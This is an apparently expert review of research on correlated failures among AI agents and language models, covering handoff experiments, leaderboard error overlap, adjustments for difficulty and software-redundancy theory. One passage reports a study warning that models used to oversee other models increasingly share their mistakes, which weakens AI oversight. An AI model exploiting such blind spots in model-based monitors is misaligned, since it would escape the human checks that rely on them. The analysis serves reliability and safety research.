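The next table gives the failure rates that follow from these counts, and the five statistics that Bhardwaj and colleagues report. The odds ratios include the Haldane–Anscombe correction.

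| | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream failure rate | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Downstream failure rate | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Co-failure expected under independence | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Co-failure observed | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Downstream failure rate after upstream failure | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Downstream failure rate after upstream success | 0.014 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
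| Jaccard overlap | 0.900 | 0.736 | 0.795 |
| Tau-a | 0.433 | 0.364 | 0.383 |
| Phi | 0.916 | 0.747 | 0.817 |
| Log odds ratio | 6.66 | 4.88 | 4.67 |
| Yule's Q | 0.9975 | 0.9849 | 0.9814 |

The agents' failures were strongly associated in every arm. Even when their models came from different vendors, the agents failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

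The arm with the strongest association depends on the measure. The downstream failure rate after an upstream failure is highest in the same-vendor arm, followed by the same-model arm and then the different-vendor arm. The same-model arm ranks first on Jaccard, tau-a, phi, the log odds ratio and Q. The same-vendor arm ranks last on Jaccard, tau-a and phi, but slightly above the different-vendor arm on the log odds ratio and Q.

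An operator who finds a bad handoff should therefore worry most about the same-vendor pair, because ministral-8b failed 97% of tasks with a bad handoff. But ministral-8b was simply a weaker agent, since it also failed 21% of the tasks on which the upstream agent had succeeded, compared with 1.4% for the second copy of mistral-small-24b.

On the registered measure, two of the three predictions came true. In the same-model arm, tau-a was positive, and the two agents succeeded together more often than the product of their success rates. The three arms did not follow the predicted order, because tau-a was lower for the same vendor than for different vendors. The registered test of the thesis compared only the same-model and different-vendor arms, and tau-a was 0.050 higher in the same-model arm (95% interval 0.039 to 0.062).

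### How a weaker model reversed the Jaccard overlap

Taken at face value, the Jaccard overlaps imply that using a second model from another vendor makes joint failure worse. The difference between those two arms is 0.059, and its interval excludes zero. The counts explain this difference.

The agents failed together on 2,289 tasks in the same-vendor arm and 1,987 in the different-vendor arm. Jaccard overlap divides this count by the number of tasks on which at least one agent failed, which was 3,112 in the same-vendor arm and 2,501 in the other. The same-vendor divisor was larger largely because ministral-8b failed alone on 757 tasks, while gemma-3-12b-it failed alone on only 225. The overlap was therefore lower in the same-vendor arm, at 0.736, despite the additional joint failures. If ministral-8b had also failed alone on 225 tasks, the overlap would have been 0.887.

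The same-vendor arm's Jaccard overlap could not have reached the different-vendor arm's 0.795, even if every upstream failure had coincided with a downstream failure. With 2,355 upstream failures and 3,046 downstream failures, the largest possible overlap is 2,355/3,046, or 0.773.

The odds ratio behaves differently because ministral-8b's odds of failing were higher than gemma-3-12b-it's by a similar factor after an upstream failure (5.0) and after an upstream success (4.1). If the two factors had been equal, the two arms would have had the same odds ratio.

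### Where the lower odds ratio came from

Replacing the second copy of mistral-small-24b with gemma-3-12b-it lowered the odds ratio from about 784 to 107. An odds ratio can fall because the new agent succeeds more often where the upstream agent failed, or because it fails more often where the upstream agent succeeded. So the large drop is not necessarily a gain for anyone who wants a second agent with different blind spots.

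The log odds ratio was 2.0 lower with gemma-3-12b-it than with the copy of mistral-small-24b. Only about a quarter of this drop came from gemma-3-12b-it getting more of the upstream agent's failed tasks right (13%, compared with 8%). The rest was unwelcome, because it came from gemma-3-12b-it failing on more of the tasks that the upstream agent had done correctly (225, compared with 52). With ministral-8b, the whole drop came from such failures, since it got only 3% of the upstream agent's failed tasks right.

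Bhardwaj and colleagues advise operators to choose a redundant agent by its model rather than its vendor. Their handoff tables support this only weakly, because a different model rescued a few more tasks in one arm and fewer in the other. A downstream agent that works from another agent's wrong answer is also a poor proxy for an independent backup.

### Two arrangements without a handoff

The researchers also ran arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's output. In one, two agents each attempted the original task, and code counted it as a success if at least one passed. In the other, three agents each attempted it, and at least two had to pass. The registered plan treated both arrangements as secondary, and the arms with three agents had only about 1,300 tasks each.

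These are the log odds ratios for the pair of agents whose sharing changed. The researchers give some of them directly, and the rest follow from the differences they report.

| | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Three separate agents | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Two separate agents | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Propagation cannot explain the association in the lower two rows, because nothing passed between the agents. Their failures must be correlated because of hard tasks, shared weaknesses or both. The same-model pair again has the strongest association, and the difference from each of the other pairs is statistically significant in all three arrangements.

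The odds ratios are also three to six times as high with a handoff as without one. Propagation would produce such a gap, but other differences between the arrangements, such as the agents' instructions, might also produce it.

The three-agent arrangement also includes a control, because two of the agents ran mistral-small-24b in every arm and only the third changed its model. If something other than the model had changed between arms, such as the mix of tasks or the load on the servers, the association between the two unchanged agents should have changed too. Their log odds ratio was 5.07 in the same-model arm, 5.23 in the same-vendor arm and 5.32 in the different-vendor arm. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared each pair of arms on all five statistics and found no significant difference in any of the fifteen comparisons.

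The fifteen null results are weaker evidence than they sound. The five statistics come from the same counts, and any two of the three differences between arms determine the third. The intervals are also wide. The interval for the difference between the two arms with substituted models runs from −0.73 to 0.54, so it would not rule out a disturbance as large as the vendor differences in the experiment. But it would rule out one as large as the model differences, and the unchanged pair's association drifted upward from arm to arm while the changed pair's fell.

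The control does not directly test the three main arms, which ran separately, but the upstream agent's failure rates provide a simple check on them. That agent used the same model in all three arms and acted before the downstream agent, so it should have failed about equally often in each. Its failure rates were 39.4%, 39.3% and 37.9%, a spread that chance could easily produce.

### The vendor result is less than a null

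Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that vendor made no reliable difference once the models already differed. On the log odds ratio, the same-vendor pair exceeded the different-vendor pair by:

- 0.21 with a handoff (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55)
- 0.50 with three separate agents (−0.04 to 1.12)
- 0.48 with two separate agents (0.05 to 0.94)

All three differences are in the predicted direction, and the last interval excludes zero. The researchers count that comparison as a conflict because the Jaccard overlap shows no difference. But they had shown that Jaccard overlap is misleading when one agent fails much more often than the other, and in this comparison the same-vendor agents' failure rates were about 20 percentage points apart.

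The average of the three differences, weighted by precision, is 0.33, with an interval from about 0.10 to 0.57. The odds ratio is therefore about 1.4 times as high for the same-vendor pair. This average is an after-the-fact calculation, and the effect is small next to the model differences, which run from 1.2 to 2.1. Still, the data fit a modest vendor effect better than no effect.

The effect looks large on another measure, Cole's coefficient, which is 0.96 in the same-model handoff arm, 0.94 in the same-vendor arm and 0.84 in the different-vendor arm. Someone who had registered this measure would have concluded that vendor matters and that sharing the exact model adds little.

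These figures can't isolate the effect of sharing a vendor, because the same-vendor arm used ministral-8b and the different-vendor arm used gemma-3-12b-it in every arrangement. Any difference between the arms could be a difference between those two models. The researchers acknowledge this and warn against basing a purchasing policy on the result.

### Upstream models served elsewhere

All three main arms accessed their models through a single intermediary. Caching or something else about its servers might have made the agents fail together, so the researchers ran two more handoff arms with an upstream model from another service and mistral-small-24b downstream. They planned 2,000 tasks for each arm.

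The arm with xAI's grok-4.5 upstream produced 1,901 usable tasks, and the rest were lost, almost all to rate limits. Grok failed on 33 tasks, and the downstream agent failed on all 33 and on 80 others. The Jaccard overlap is only 0.29, but the log odds ratio is 7.31, higher than in any of the main arms.

Grok never failed alone, so one cell of the table is empty and the odds ratio depends on the 0.5 that the correction adds to that cell. Adding 0.1 instead would raise the log odds ratio to 8.9. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Grok and mistral-small-24b are more alike than two copies of mistral-small-24b. The published interval, 6.90 to 7.70, ignores this uncertainty because bootstrap resampling cannot put a count in an empty cell. mistral-small-24b failed on all 33 tasks that Grok failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate as low as 89% on such tasks. That rate would lower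 the log odds ratio to about 5.2, which is still far from zero. The association therefore exists outside the original service, but its size is very uncertain.

The arm with Meta's muse-spark-1.2 upstream is much weaker evidence. The model returned an empty response on 1,352 of the 2,000 tasks, and only 635 tasks were usable. The agents failed together on one of these. The model might well have failed the tasks it didn't answer, so the usable tasks may be easier than the full set.

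The original service was also less uniform than "a single provider" suggests. According to its *provider routing* page, OpenRouter spreads requests for one model over several hosts. It picks among them at random, with weights that change as hosts slow down or return errors. A fault on one host is therefore a less likely explanation of the main results. But unless the researchers fixed the host, the mix of hosts behind a model may have changed from one arm to the next.

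In the Grok arm, mistral-small-24b failed on 5.9% of tasks when it was downstream from Grok, compared with 37.2% when it was downstream from another copy of itself and about 39% when it worked alone as one of the three separate agents. The researchers mention this difference only in passing. The same-model arm is a safer comparison than the different-vendor arm, because the researchers' replication table also lists mistral-small-24b as the downstream model in the different-vendor arm, which contradicts their description of that arm.

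So mistral-small-24b could finish most of these tasks when it received good work, but with a handoff from another copy of itself it did about as well as it would have alone. This fits a mixed explanation of the joint failures in the same-model arm. The two copies would have failed on many of the same tasks even without any contact. A correct handoff could have helped the downstream copy succeed on those tasks, but the upstream copy had no correct answer to pass on.

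### Same model, or same ability?

Bhardwaj and colleagues say the most serious threat to their conclusion is that model and ability were confounded. Each substitute model also differed in ability from the one it replaced. Two agents of equal ability tend to struggle with the same tasks, whoever trained them.

The problem is severe for ministral-8b. It is milder than the researchers suggest for gemma-3-12b-it, because that model's failure rate (36.9%) happens to be almost identical to that of the model it replaced (37.2%). With rates this close, the choice of measure hardly matters, and every measure in the table is lower in the different-vendor arm than in the same-model arm. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that sharing a model increases joint failure.

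However, models with equal totals might still have different weaknesses, with one failing mostly on refunds and the other mostly on order arithmetic. A breakdown by the six task types would easily show this, but the researchers don't report one for any of their results. Without it, the size of the association is also hard to interpret, because differences in difficulty between task types could produce a similar one. Suppose two agents each fail 99% of the tasks of two types and 6% of the tasks of the other four, with no dependence within a type. On 6,000 tasks split evenly among the types, they would both fail on about 1,975, each fail alone on about 245 and both succeed on about 3,535. The different-vendor table has 1,987 joint failures, 289 and 225 tasks that only one agent failed, and 3,499 joint successes.

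We don't know whether the real failures cluster like this, because the task-by-task logs are available only on request, although the task generators and scoring code are public. Six task types are also a narrow base for a general claim. The bootstrap treated every task as independent evidence, which is reasonable for describing these six generators but understates the uncertainty in predicting results for a new one.

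The low temperature may also have inflated the same-model result. Two copies of a model given the same prompt at a temperature of 0.2 will often produce almost the same answer, right or wrong. The experiment never varied the temperature, so it cannot show how much of the overlap would remain at a higher temperature, where answers vary more.

The experiment has two other, smaller weaknesses. The arms did not use the same tasks, because the code chose each task from an identifier that included the arm's name. With 6,000 tasks per arm, the mix of task types would differ only slightly by chance, so this loses some precision but does not favour any arm. The arms also ran one after another, within about four hours on a single day. Interleaving them would have been safer, but the unchanged pair and the steady upstream failure rates are both evidence against a large drift.

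The choice of statistic deserves more suspicion. The researchers had registered tau-a and switched to the log odds ratio for the comparison between arms after they saw the reversal. They disclose this and report all five statistics for the handoff arms. The same-model result holds on all five, but the vendor result depends on which statistic is used. On tau-a, the same-vendor arm had the *weaker* association, with intervals that do not overlap, which contradicts the registered prediction. On the log odds ratio, the vendor result is null.

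The models in the main arms were also mid-sized open models, and they failed on well over a third of fairly simple business tasks. Much stronger models would fail far less often and perhaps for different reasons. The researchers expect the effect to have the same direction on other kinds of task, but they make no claim about its size there and say they have not tested it on frontier models.

### The assumption concerned sound handoffs

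The experiment's stated purpose was to test an assumption in the first version of the framework, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026). That paper bounds a chain's reliability by multiplying the probabilities that the upstream agent meets its contract, that the handoff meets its specification and that the downstream agent meets its contract. The multiplication relies on this condition:

P(downstream succeeds | upstream succeeds and handoff is sound) = P(downstream succeeds | handoff is sound)

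Both sides of the condition are restricted to tasks with a sound handoff. The three co-failure tables include every task, so a strong association in them does not refute the condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report separate tables for tasks with a sound handoff.

In the extreme case where the handoff is sound exactly when the upstream agent succeeds, the two sides of the equation describe the same tasks, so the condition holds whatever the odds ratio in the full table. A bad estimate of the chain's reliability would then come from using the wrong success rate for the downstream agent. In the same-model arm, the downstream agent succeeded on 98.6% of the tasks that the upstream agent got right. Multiplying that by the upstream agent's success rate of 60.6% gives the observed 59.7%, while using the downstream agent's overall success rate of 62.8% gives 38%.

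To test the condition itself, the researchers would have to grade each handoff as well as each agent. They could then take only the tasks with sound handoffs and check whether the downstream agent failed more often when the upstream agent had broken its contract. If it did, the condition would be false.

The arrangements without a handoff come closer to such a test than the 18,000 main tasks do. Each agent there started from the original task, so a bad input from another agent cannot account for the association. Mistral-small-24b and gemma-3-12b-it come from different companies, but their failures had odds ratios of about 19 and 26 without any contact between the agents. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* is therefore too optimistic in its remark on correlated failures. It treats the condition as met when agents run on separate instances of a model or on models from different providers, and it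 warns only about agents that share a model.

### A design that would separate identity from ability

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose pairing two models that come from different training lineages but fail equally often on the tasks. If the mixed pair still had a weaker association than a same-model pair, a difference in overall ability could not be the reason. Finding such models requires a calibration run, which the registered plan did not include. If one had been added afterwards, the affected arms would no longer have counted as confirmatory.

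Matching would not be enough, because mistral-small-24b was the upstream agent in every main arm and the only model that the experiment paired with itself. The strong association between its two copies could be peculiar to that model. A crossed design would deal with this. Call the matched models M and G, and run all four combinations of upstream and downstream agent. If L is the log odds ratio, with the upstream model written first, the effect of sharing a model is

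½(L_MM + L_GG) − ½(L_MG + L_GM)

Each model appears once upstream and once downstream in both the same-model average and the mixed-model average, so whatever it adds to the log odds ratio merely by being upstream or downstream cancels in the subtraction. Suppose the four values were 6.6 for M with M, 5.0 for G with G, 4.7 for M with G and 4.5 for G with M. Comparing M with M against M with G, as the existing experiment does, gives a difference of 1.9. The crossed estimate is the same-model average minus the mixed-model average, or 5.8 − 4.6 = 1.2.

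The calibration should use clean inputs and match the models within each task type, since equal totals across task types are not enough. All four combinations should then receive the same tasks in interleaved order. The researchers could also save each upstream output and give the identical text to both downstream models, so the two runs differ only in the model that reads it. Giving every agent the original task in a further run would show how much of the sharing effect exists without a handoff.

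This need not take more tasks than the original experiment. If the counts were similar to those in the same-model and different-vendor arms, 600 tasks per combination would give the crossed estimate a standard error of about 0.4, small enough to detect an effect of 2. Each crossed set would take 2,400 tasks, so 18,000 tasks would cover seven pairs of models. Some pairs could share a vendor and others not, and the spread of the seven estimates would show whether the result depends on the choice of models.

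## Shared wrong answers on public leaderboards, before and after adjusting for difficulty

Seven pairs of models would still be a small sample. Researchers can compare thousands of pairs on public leaderboards, because every model answers the same questions and some leaderboards publish every answer. The models never see one another's answers, so shared wrong answers must come from questions that are hard for models in general or from weaknesses that particular models have in common. Researchers using the same leaderboards disagree about how much each contributes.

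### Two wrong models, one wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. They took 349 models and 12,032 questions from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

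If two models each picked at random among the wrong options of a question with k options, they would agree with probability 1/(k − 1). This chance rate is one-third on HELM and averages 0.127 on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options. Actual agreement averaged 0.60 on HELM and 0.423 on Hugging Face, and was above chance for 97.5% of pairs on HELM and every pair on Hugging Face. Average agreement was 1.8 times chance on HELM and 3.3 times chance on Hugging Face, but the ratio has a lower maximum on HELM because agreement cannot exceed 1. As a share of the maximum possible excess over chance, the excess was 0.40 on HELM and 0.34 on Hugging Face.

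A few pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. An operator who bought one of these models as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

This measure takes only the tasks in the both-fail cell of the co-failure table and divides them into those where the two models gave the same wrong answer and those where they gave different ones. It differs from a co-failure rate because two models could fail together exactly as often as independence predicts and still give the same wrong answer every time they did. Whether the wrong answers match matters most in a vote, where two identical wrong answers can defeat a correct one. It doesn't matter in a chain that needs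 both agents to be right.

The chance baseline is also too low if some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose the three wrong options of a HELM question attract 75%, 15% and 10% of the models that get it wrong, and each model chooses independently. Two wrong models then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595, which is almost exactly the HELM average even though the models chose independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are closer to the right answer and that some questions are harder, but they leave it to future work to develop a measure that accounts for this.

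### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which pairs of models agreed more often. The coefficients below are changes in how often two models agree when both are wrong, so 0.066 means an increase of 6.6 percentage points. Accuracy is measured in standard deviations from the average model.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
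| Same base architecture | 0.076 | not included |
| One model's accuracy | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| The other model's accuracy | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| Product of the two accuracies | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Share of variation explained | 34% | 61% |

On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 14 percentage points more often than two average models. Being from the same company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points, which is less than the effect of sharing a company or an architecture.

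The researchers conclude that more accurate models make more similar errors. But on Hugging Face, nearly half of the 5 points come from the product of the two models' accuracies relative to the average, which is also positive when both models are below average. Two models that are each one standard deviation below average agree about as often as two average ones, while a strong model and a weak one agree about 2 points less. So part of the apparent effect of higher accuracy comes from the two models having similar accuracy.

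The company coefficients are small and positive, which fits the modest vendor effect in the handoff experiment. However, the HELM company coefficient may include some of the effect of a shared architecture, which the regression leaves out because the makers of proprietary models often don't publish it. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the company coefficient was 0.021 with a standard error of 0.012, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The standard errors for the leaderboards are far smaller, but the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 348 of them.

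The accuracy result could also arise because each pair is scored on a different set of questions, those both models got wrong. Two strong models answer the straightforward questions correctly, so their joint errors are mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions, and two strong models both choose the true answer to those and are marked wrong. Suppose they also both answer another 5% of questions incorrectly and agree there only by chance, a third of the time. They would then agree on 58% of their joint errors. A weaker pair that both answered 27% of questions incorrectly, also agreeing only by chance, would agree on at most 40% of theirs.

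### A similarity score that uses every question

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures similarity on all the questions, not only those that both models got wrong. It adapts an older measure, error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were independent, given each model's accuracy. Error consistency equals phi when the two models have the same failure rate. The paper's version, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), takes each model's confidence into account and no longer counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as error consistency does.

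A language model gives each option a probability. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. This gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, then

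expected agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on one option per question. Both are right on 450 questions and both are wrong on 250. The table gives the three measures if the models choose the same wrong answer on 150 of those 250 questions, and if they do so on only 83, about as many as chance predicts.

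| | 150 shared wrong answers | 83 shared wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong (chance is 0.33) | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CAPA | 0.32 | 0.20 |

In the right-hand column, Kim and colleagues' measure shows no excess agreement, although the two models fail together on 250 questions, compared with 160 expected if their failures were independent. CAPA is still positive because it counts the questions that both models got right. Both co-failure and shared wrong answers raise CAPA, so a high value alone doesn't show which is responsible.

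CAPA's use of probabilities works less well than its motivation suggests. Goel and colleagues want a measure that recognises two models as similar when both are nearly undecided between two options, one at 49% and 51% and the other at 51% and 49%. They contrast this pair with one in which one model is 99% sure of an option and the other is only 51% sure of it. But their formula gives the undecided pair a lower observed agreement (0.4998) than the other pair (0.5098). The formula measures how often sampled answers would match, and even two copies of the same undecided model would match only about half the time.

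Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. They warn that as models' mistakes become harder to find, people will rely more on other models to find them, while those models increasingly make the same mistakes.

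They also checked whether question difficulty could explain this trend. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. This conclusion applies only to the trend, not to how much of the overall level of similarity comes from difficulty.

### What difficulty can do by itself

Suppose that 37% of tasks are hard and each of two agents fails on 95% of those. The other 63% are easy and each agent fails on 3% of them. Within each group the agents' failures are independent. These are the expected counts for 10,000 tasks, rounded:

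| | Both fail | Upstream only | Downstream only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 3,339 | 176 | 176 | 9 | 1 |
| Easy tasks | 6 | 183 | 183 | 5,928 | 1 |
| All tasks | 3,345 | 359 | 359 | 5,937 | 154 |

An odds ratio of 154 is a log odds ratio of 5.04. In the handoff experiment, two copies of one model working separately had a log odds ratio of about 5.0, at a similar failure rate. Pooling alone can therefore produce an association as strong as the one measured in that experiment.

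Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, a NASA memorandum, worked out the general rule. They were studying systems in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that such teams might write that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs, and using the fact that the mean of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, gives

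P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, the mean failure rate is 0.370 and its square is 0.137. The variance in failure rate across inputs is 0.37 × 0.63 × (0.95 − 0.03)² = 0.197. Adding this variance to the squared mean gives the joint failure rate of 0.334. The independence product leaves out the variance, so it is correct only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee also work through an invented case in which failures are rare. On 99% of inputs, no program fails, and on any input at most 10% of programs fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000, but two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. The result for pairs is an average over all the pairs one might draw,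 so a particular pair might have no failures in common.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = mean of θ₁ × mean of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

A covariance can be negative. Suppose half the tasks are refunds and half are orders, and one agent fails on 30% of refunds and 10% of orders while the other fails on 10% of refunds and 30% of orders. If their failures are independent within each task type, they fail together on 3% of tasks, compared with the 4% predicted by independence across all tasks. Littlewood and Miller stress that joint failures can be rarer than independence predicts, and this is the main theoretical reason for combining agents with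 different strengths. But *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this work by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), still describes the actual amount of dependence in a system as hard to assess.

Differences in question difficulty can also make failures more correlated as accuracy rises. Suppose half of a test's questions are hard. Weak models fail on 90% of the hard half and 70% of the rest, while strong models fail on 85% and 5%. If failures are independent within each half, phi is 0.06 for two weak models and 0.65 for two strong ones. Phi is lower for the weak models because they fail often on both halves, so difficulty affects their results less. Ruling out this explanation for Goel and colleagues' trend would require finding the trend among questions of nearly equal difficulty. Comparing similarity on harder and easier questions does not establish that. *The Effect of Testing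 on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* raises a similar possibility for ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

Most of the disagreement about the leaderboards comes from using different definitions of a task's difficulty for language models. One definition is how often a particular model fails when someone runs it on the task repeatedly. Two copies of that model that never communicate are then independent on every task by construction, so all their shared failures are attributed to difficulty. Another definition is the share of other models that fail on the task, in which case any failures the two copies share beyond what that difficulty predicts count as a weakness of their own.

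### Comparing tasks of equal difficulty

The simplest remedy is to make a separate co-failure table for each level of difficulty, a method known as stratification. Analysts often combine the separate tables into one figure, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio. If N is the number of tasks in a table, the formula is

Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio = sum of (n₁₁n₀₀ / N) ÷ sum of (n₁₀n₀₁ / N)

with both sums running over the tables. For the hard and easy tasks above, the two sums are equal and the odds ratio is 1, as it should be. It also avoids the pooling problem of the odds ratio. Where simple and hard tasks each had an odds ratio of 9 but the pooled figure was 5.4, the Mantel–Haenszel figure is 9.

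The formula works well with small tables, because an empty cell in one of them doesn't make the result infinite. However, it gives a single average, which won't show whether two agents' failures are linked only on hard tasks. Analysts should therefore report the separate tables as well.

Stratification depends heavily on how accurately the analyst classifies tasks by difficulty. If the analyst misclassifies 10% of the hard tasks as easy and 10% of the easy tasks as hard, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 56 instead of 1, even though the agents are independent on every task. Stratification then lowers the log odds ratio only from 5.0 to 4.0. An association that remains after a rough adjustment for difficulty may therefore still come from difficulty.

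The analyst must also classify tasks by difficulty without using the two agents' own results. If a task counts as hard whenever both agents fail on it, neither the hard group nor the easy group can show a positive association, even if one exists. Using the failure rates of a panel of other models avoids this problem.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, replaces the groups with a continuous scale. A common version gives each model j an ability θⱼ (a different use of the letter from Eckhardt and Lee's) and each question i two numbers:

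P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Φ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The number dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software estimates all these numbers together from the table of right and wrong answers.

Suppose two models have an ability of 1, and a is 1 throughout. Each succeeds with probability 0.84 on an easy question with d = 0, and with probability 0.16 on a hard one with d = −2. The analyst subtracts these probabilities from the results, scored 1 or 0, and correlates the residuals. If both models fail on the easy question, their residuals are both −0.84 and the product is 0.71. If both fail on the hard one, the product is only 0.025. A joint failure on a question both models were likely to get right therefore counts almost thirty times as much as one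 on a question they were likely to get wrong.

This version assumes that one scale of difficulty fits every model. Two models that are both good at history and bad at algebra will still have correlated residuals, because a single ability score cannot capture how their ability varies by subject.

### The leaderboards after adjustment

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this method to somewhat larger sets of models from the same two leaderboards, 72 on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote Kim and colleagues' study. "Monoculture" usually means that models agree more than they should. Jo, Garg and Raghavan mainly argue that how much models "should" agree depends on the null model, which describes how often they would agree if nothing linked them beyond the factors it includes. Kim and colleagues' null model includes the number of options,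 and Goel and colleagues' also includes accuracy, but neither includes difficulty.

Jo and colleagues treated each pairing of a question with an answer option as a separate item, which turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items. A model gets an item right by choosing the correct option or by not choosing a wrong one. A tempting wrong option is therefore a difficult item, so the adjustment accounts for how tempting each wrong answer is as well as how hard the question is. They got much the same result when they repeated the analysis with whole questions as items.

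With every item given the same difficulty, the models' residuals were strongly correlated, slightly more so than under the two earlier measures. When difficulty could vary between items, the correlations fell substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Comparing these two fits is the most informative because they differ only in how they treat difficulty, whereas the earlier measures are different statistics. The paper shows the fall in heat maps and gives no average, so it is hard to say what fraction of the original correlation remained.

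Fitting a difficulty to each item makes the residuals on it roughly cancel across models, so even fully independent models would have an average residual correlation of about −1/(m − 1) for m models, or −0.014 for 72. The slightly negative values therefore don't mean that the models avoid one another's mistakes.

### Why a good fit proves little

The fall in correlation alone cannot establish that the models fail together because some questions are hard. A null model with enough freedom will remove any correlation. Jo and colleagues prove this, and the idea behind the proof is simple enough to try on the VAT table.

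The 1,000 invoices fall into four kinds: 150 that both agents fail, 50 that only the upstream agent fails, 150 that only the downstream agent fails and 650 that neither fails. If we define an invoice's "difficulty" as its kind, both outcomes are certain at each difficulty, so knowing one agent's result adds nothing about the other's, and the failures are independent. The null model then fits the table perfectly without explaining the failures. For m models, 2ᵐ kinds of task are always enough to get a perfect fit this way.

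Less extreme null models also reduce the residual correlations. Raising the number of abilities per language model from one to 64, so that each could have many separate strengths, shrank the correlations towards zero on both leaderboards. The paper proves that this must happen if the richer null models can come arbitrarily close to the real distribution of answers. The data therefore cannot determine how rich the null model should be, and the analyst has to decide which kinds of agreement count as ordinary.

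### Why adding different models brings the correlation back

The other experiment in the paper kept the same null model, with one ability per language model and varying difficulty, but changed which language models were included in the fit. When Jo and colleagues fitted the null model to OpenAI's models alone, their residuals looked almost uncorrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlations among the OpenAI models rose, although the OpenAI models' answers had not changed.

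An invented example shows why. Suppose a question defeats all eight models of one family and that the only other models in the data, two outsiders, answer it correctly. Its failure rate is 80%, so it looks hard, and two members of the family would be expected to fail together on it 64% of the time. Add forty more outsiders that all answer correctly, and the failure rate drops to 16%. The expected joint failure rate drops to less than 3%, and the family's shared failure now stands out. (This ignores differences in ability, which the real fit includes.)

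The same pattern appeared with 57 simple models trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of them were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. When the data included only random forests, the fit attributed their shared errors to hard cases. Adding other types of model revealed the correlation between the random forests' errors.

Another theorem describes how unstable the fit is. Suppose two sets of difficulties and abilities reproduce the fitted probabilities to within a small error ε. The distance between them, ignoring changes that leave every probability the same, can be of order ε/√h, where h measures how much the models and questions vary in the direction in which they vary least. If h falls to a quarter of its value, this bound doubles. The paper therefore describes measuring monoculture as hard "precisely when monoculture exists",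 because a collection of similar models gives little basis for separating hard questions from shared weaknesses.

However, adding more varied models helps only if they are a fair guide to which cases are difficult. The last step of the income experiment added 25 artificial programs whose chance of success was the same on every case. These made difficulty look more uniform than it is, which made the other programs look more correlated. The step was meant to show an extreme case, but anyone could increase the apparent monoculture on a leaderboard in the same way, by adding models that guess.

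### What each side can claim

Jo and colleagues leave open whether HELM's models are close to independent once difficulty is fixed, or are all so alike that their shared weaknesses look like difficulty. They find the second possibility plausible, partly because they say HELM contains only closed models. This claim is wrong, since they elsewhere describe HELM as including open models, and Kim and colleagues' list of its models includes some from Meta and DeepSeek. The models may still be that similar for other reasons.

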